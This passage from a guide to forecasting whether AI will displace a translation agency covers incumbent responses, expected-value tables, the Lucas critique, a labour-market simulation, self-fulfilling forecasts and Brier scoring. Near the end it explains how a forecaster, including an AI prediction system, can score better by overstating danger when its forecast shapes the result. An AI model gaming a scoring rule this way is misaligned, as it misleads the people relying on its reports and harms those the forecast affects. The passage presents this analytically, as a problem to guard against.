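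A legal barrier works differently because it doesn't depend on value for money. If a rule keeps AI out until 2030, the entrant can take over when the rule ends or when it catches up, whichever is later. A three-year rule adds no delay beyond the other responses for the slower entrant, which needs five years to catch up, but it adds more than two years for the faster one. Rules, guarantees and exclusive contracts therefore matter more when AI improves faster, provided that customers can't get around them.

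Even after the AI service catches up, clients who trust the agency may not switch for an equal offer. If they move only when the AI service is 50% better, the slower entrant needs 3.3 years instead of 2.1, even if the agency does nothing. The forecaster then has to add the time until existing contracts end.

To get a probability from the formula, the forecaster can fix the date and solve for e. For the service to catch up within three years, it must improve by 26% a year if the agency does nothing, 45% if the agency improves by 15% a year, and 59% if the agency also cuts its prices by 25%. The forecaster then only has to judge how likely the service is to improve that fast in each case.

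### Combining the responses into one probability

The forecaster now has a chance for each move and a chance of displacement if the incumbent makes that move. Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives the overall forecast. The numbers are again illustrative, and a better service here includes one that uses AI.

| What the agency does | Chance that it does this | Chance of displacement if it does | Product |
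|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Offers a better service | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Cuts its prices | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Gets a legal barrier | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.55 |

A forecaster who assumes the agency won't respond would publish 0.8, the figure in the first row. Accounting for its possible responses gives 0.55. Ni and colleagues use the same formula for Diplomacy and betting markets. They weight the outcome of each action the other players might take by how likely that action is, then add up the results.

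The rows must not overlap, but incumbents often make several moves at once. The effects of these moves can't simply be added together, because the moves partly protect the same clients. Compared with doing nothing, the better service lowers the chance of displacement by 0.2, the price cut by 0.3 and the legal barrier by 0.5. Subtracting all three from the 0.8 chance when the incumbent does nothing gives −0.2, which is impossible.

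Giving each likely combination its own row avoids the problem. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the agency both improves its service and cuts its prices, which leaves 0.2 for each move alone. The table then has five rows with a chance of 0.2 each. If the combination lowers the chance of displacement to 0.4, the total chance of displacement is 0.52. The change from 0.55 is small compared with the change from 0.8, so a forecaster short of time should include only the obvious combinations.

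Copying the third column from historical records is an easy mistake. Firms tend to cut prices when they are already losing customers, so many price-cutters in the records failed for reasons other than the price cut. The column should show what would happen to this agency if it cut its prices, which may be better than what happened to the average price-cutter.

The agency's translators need a separate table, because the agency could keep its clients by offering a better service that relies on AI but still let its translators go. Raising the second row from 0.6 to 0.9 and leaving the rest unchanged gives a 0.64 chance that the translators are displaced, compared with 0.55 for the firm.

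### Why past trends stop holding

A forecaster could skip these steps and extend a trend instead. If the agency has lost 2% of its clients every month for a year, the forecaster can easily work out when half will be gone.

The economist Robert Lucas explained what is wrong with this in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), an essay on the models that governments used to choose economic policies. These models relied on relationships measured in past data, such as the one between households' income and their spending. But such relationships result from people's decisions, which depend on what they expect. Households spend more of a rise in income if they expect it to last than if they think it is temporary. A government that relies on a relationship measured when most changes were temporary will therefore underestimate how much a permanent tax cut would raise spending.

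Lucas accepted that the models made good short-term forecasts, because people usually adapt slowly and forecasters keep adjusting their equations. But this success was no evidence that the models could predict the effects of a new policy. Similarly, the 2% trend may predict next month's losses very well, but it describes an owner who hasn't yet decided to do anything, and the losses will probably push the owner to act.

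Models can instead include the decisions, so that the trend changes when people's circumstances do. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) does this for a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. Its model has 300 human workers and 25 firms. Each firm hires the cheapest applicant who can do the job, and dismisses a person if the wages it would save over 12 periods exceed the cost of firing. In the main version, AI costs 70% of a human wage.

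Fofanah first ran the model with a fixed number of jobs, so that every AI hire took a job from a person, and unemployment rose by 23.7 percentage points. Fofanah then let firms add jobs when that was profitable, because cheaper labour lets them sell more at lower prices, and unemployment rose by 4.1 points. Firms dismissed about 22 people in a typical run, and 94% of them later found work again.

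Fofanah's result depends heavily on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Unemployment rose by 7.2 points at an elasticity of 1.5, but by only 0.3 points at 8. Forecasts of job losses in an occupation should therefore consider whether its customers would buy much more at a lower price. If translation were cheaper, businesses might have many more web pages translated, but people wouldn't need more translations of their birth certificates.

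When AI cost as much as a person, firms dismissed nobody, yet unemployment rose by 9.2 points, more than when AI was cheap. Firms expanded from 250 positions without AI to only 277, compared with 312 when AI was cheap. AI applicants also won many of the openings because they applied constantly. A forecaster who tracked only layoffs would have found no displacement.

The model isn't a forecast, and Fofanah says its parameters describe no real market. Wages can't fall in it, and about 28% of its workers are unemployed even without AI. The cheapest AI Fofanah tested cost 70% of a wage, while the agency's competitor charges a tenth of the agency's price, so the finding that cheaper AI displaces fewer people may not hold at prices that low. The model also includes less resistance than the paper's title might suggest. Firms expand because it is profitable, and workers look for other jobs, but nobody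 accepts lower pay, joins a union or asks for a new law. The model is mainly useful here for showing how much a forecast can change when it includes just one kind of adjustment.

### When people react to the forecast itself

Publishing a forecast can change what happens. If the trade association reads that most translation agencies will fail, it may start the campaign that saves them, making the forecast self-defeating. Such a forecast might seem impossible to get right, because people would always react to it.

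In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) showed that a published forecast can often be correct even when people react to it. Let P be the forecast and R(P) the outcome after people have read it. The forecast is correct if P = R(P), meaning that P is a fixed point of R.

Suppose that the chance of displacement is 0.8 if nobody publishes anything, and that publishing a forecast lowers it by half of the published figure:

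p = 0.8 − 0.5 × P

If a forecaster publishes 0.8, people react strongly enough to reduce the chance to 0.4. Publishing 0.4 would also be wrong, because the weaker reaction would leave the chance at 0.6. The self-consistent forecast is 0.8 / 1.5, or about 0.53, because that is the chance after people read the forecast and react.

Grunberg and Modigliani proved that such a figure exists as long as R stays within limits and is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in the outcome. R can fail to be continuous. Suppose that the association campaigns only if the published chance is above 0.5, and that its campaign cuts the real chance from 0.8 to 0.3. Any forecast above 0.5 is then too high and any other is too low, so no published number is right. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved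 economy with uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

A greater difficulty in practice is knowing R, including how many people will believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If readers react half as strongly as expected, the self-consistent figure in the example is 0.64 instead of 0.53. Nobody can measure R for a translation agency. Most forecasts also have no effect worth adjusting for, since the people who could react never read them. An adjustment makes sense mainly when the forecaster is famous and the incumbents are few and still have time to act.

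Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. Palacio-Vera distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers avoiding a traffic jam, from people who do the same, such as savers in a bank run. If clients read that the agency will close, they may leave before it does, and its best translators may leave too. A displacement forecast can alarm both the owner and the clients, and whether this makes it less or more accurate depends on who reacts more.

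### Separate questions for each step

A forecaster who wrongly predicts that the agency will lose most of its clients learns very little from the error. AI may have improved more slowly than expected, or the agency may have responded well. To find out which, the forecaster should write separate questions about AI's capability, the incumbent's response and the outcome, each with a date and a clear way to decide the answer.

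A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. The example below uses made-up results.

| Question | Forecast | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, will clients be unable to tell AI translations from the agency's on 90% of its documents? | 0.70 | Yes | 0.09 |
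| By the end of 2027, will the agency's main response be a price cut? | 0.30 | Yes | 0.49 |
| If so, will it lose most of its clients by the end of 2028? | 0.50 | No | 0.25 |
| Whatever it does, will it lose most of its clients by the end of 2028? | 0.55 | No | 0.30 |

A forecaster who assumed that the agency would not respond, and published 0.8, would score 0.64 on the last question. The first row shows that the capability forecast was good, so slow progress in AI does not explain the agency's survival. The 0.49 is high, but it is better than the 0.56 that a guess of 0.25 would have scored with four possible responses.

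Without the separate questions, two errors can cancel out. Suppose a forecaster gives the agency a good chance of surviving because they expect AI to stay poor at translation. In fact AI becomes excellent, and the agency survives by adopting it. The outcome forecast scores well, and the forecaster then makes the same mistake about an agency that doesn't adopt AI. In Todd's scoring, many of the forecasters who underestimated AI's progress were right that it would have little effect on employment so far. Le and colleagues score their predictions separately for a similar reason. A model that correctly predicts whether a group will gain or lose may still fail to identify which groups a policy affects.

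Only one of the questions about responses gets tested for each agency. If the agency cuts its prices, nobody learns whether 0.3 was a good estimate for a legal barrier. The forecaster can't test the numbers on one agency anyway, because a 0.55 chance is consistent with either result. The forecaster can instead ask the same questions about thirty or forty agencies and check that about half of those with forecasts near 0.5 lost most of their clients. The larger group also provides examples of each response.

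Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting what they really believe, which makes it what statisticians call a proper scoring rule. This property fails if the forecast affects the result. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* analyses this problem for AI systems that make predictions.

Suppose clients leave any agency that a famous forecaster predicts AI will displace, so that the chance of displacement is 0.1 plus 0.8 times the published forecast. The self-consistent forecast is 0.5, with an expected score of 0.25. But if the forecaster announces that displacement is certain, the chance rises to 0.9 and the expected score improves to 0.1. The forecaster gets a better score by overstating the danger, which harms the agency's clients and translators. A forecaster with that much influence can avoid the problem by having a third party keep the forecast sealed until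 the date has passed.

Forecasters should ask a separate question about the agency's translators, for example whether it will employ fewer than 15 at the end of 2028. Headcount is often easier for outsiders to find than a client list.
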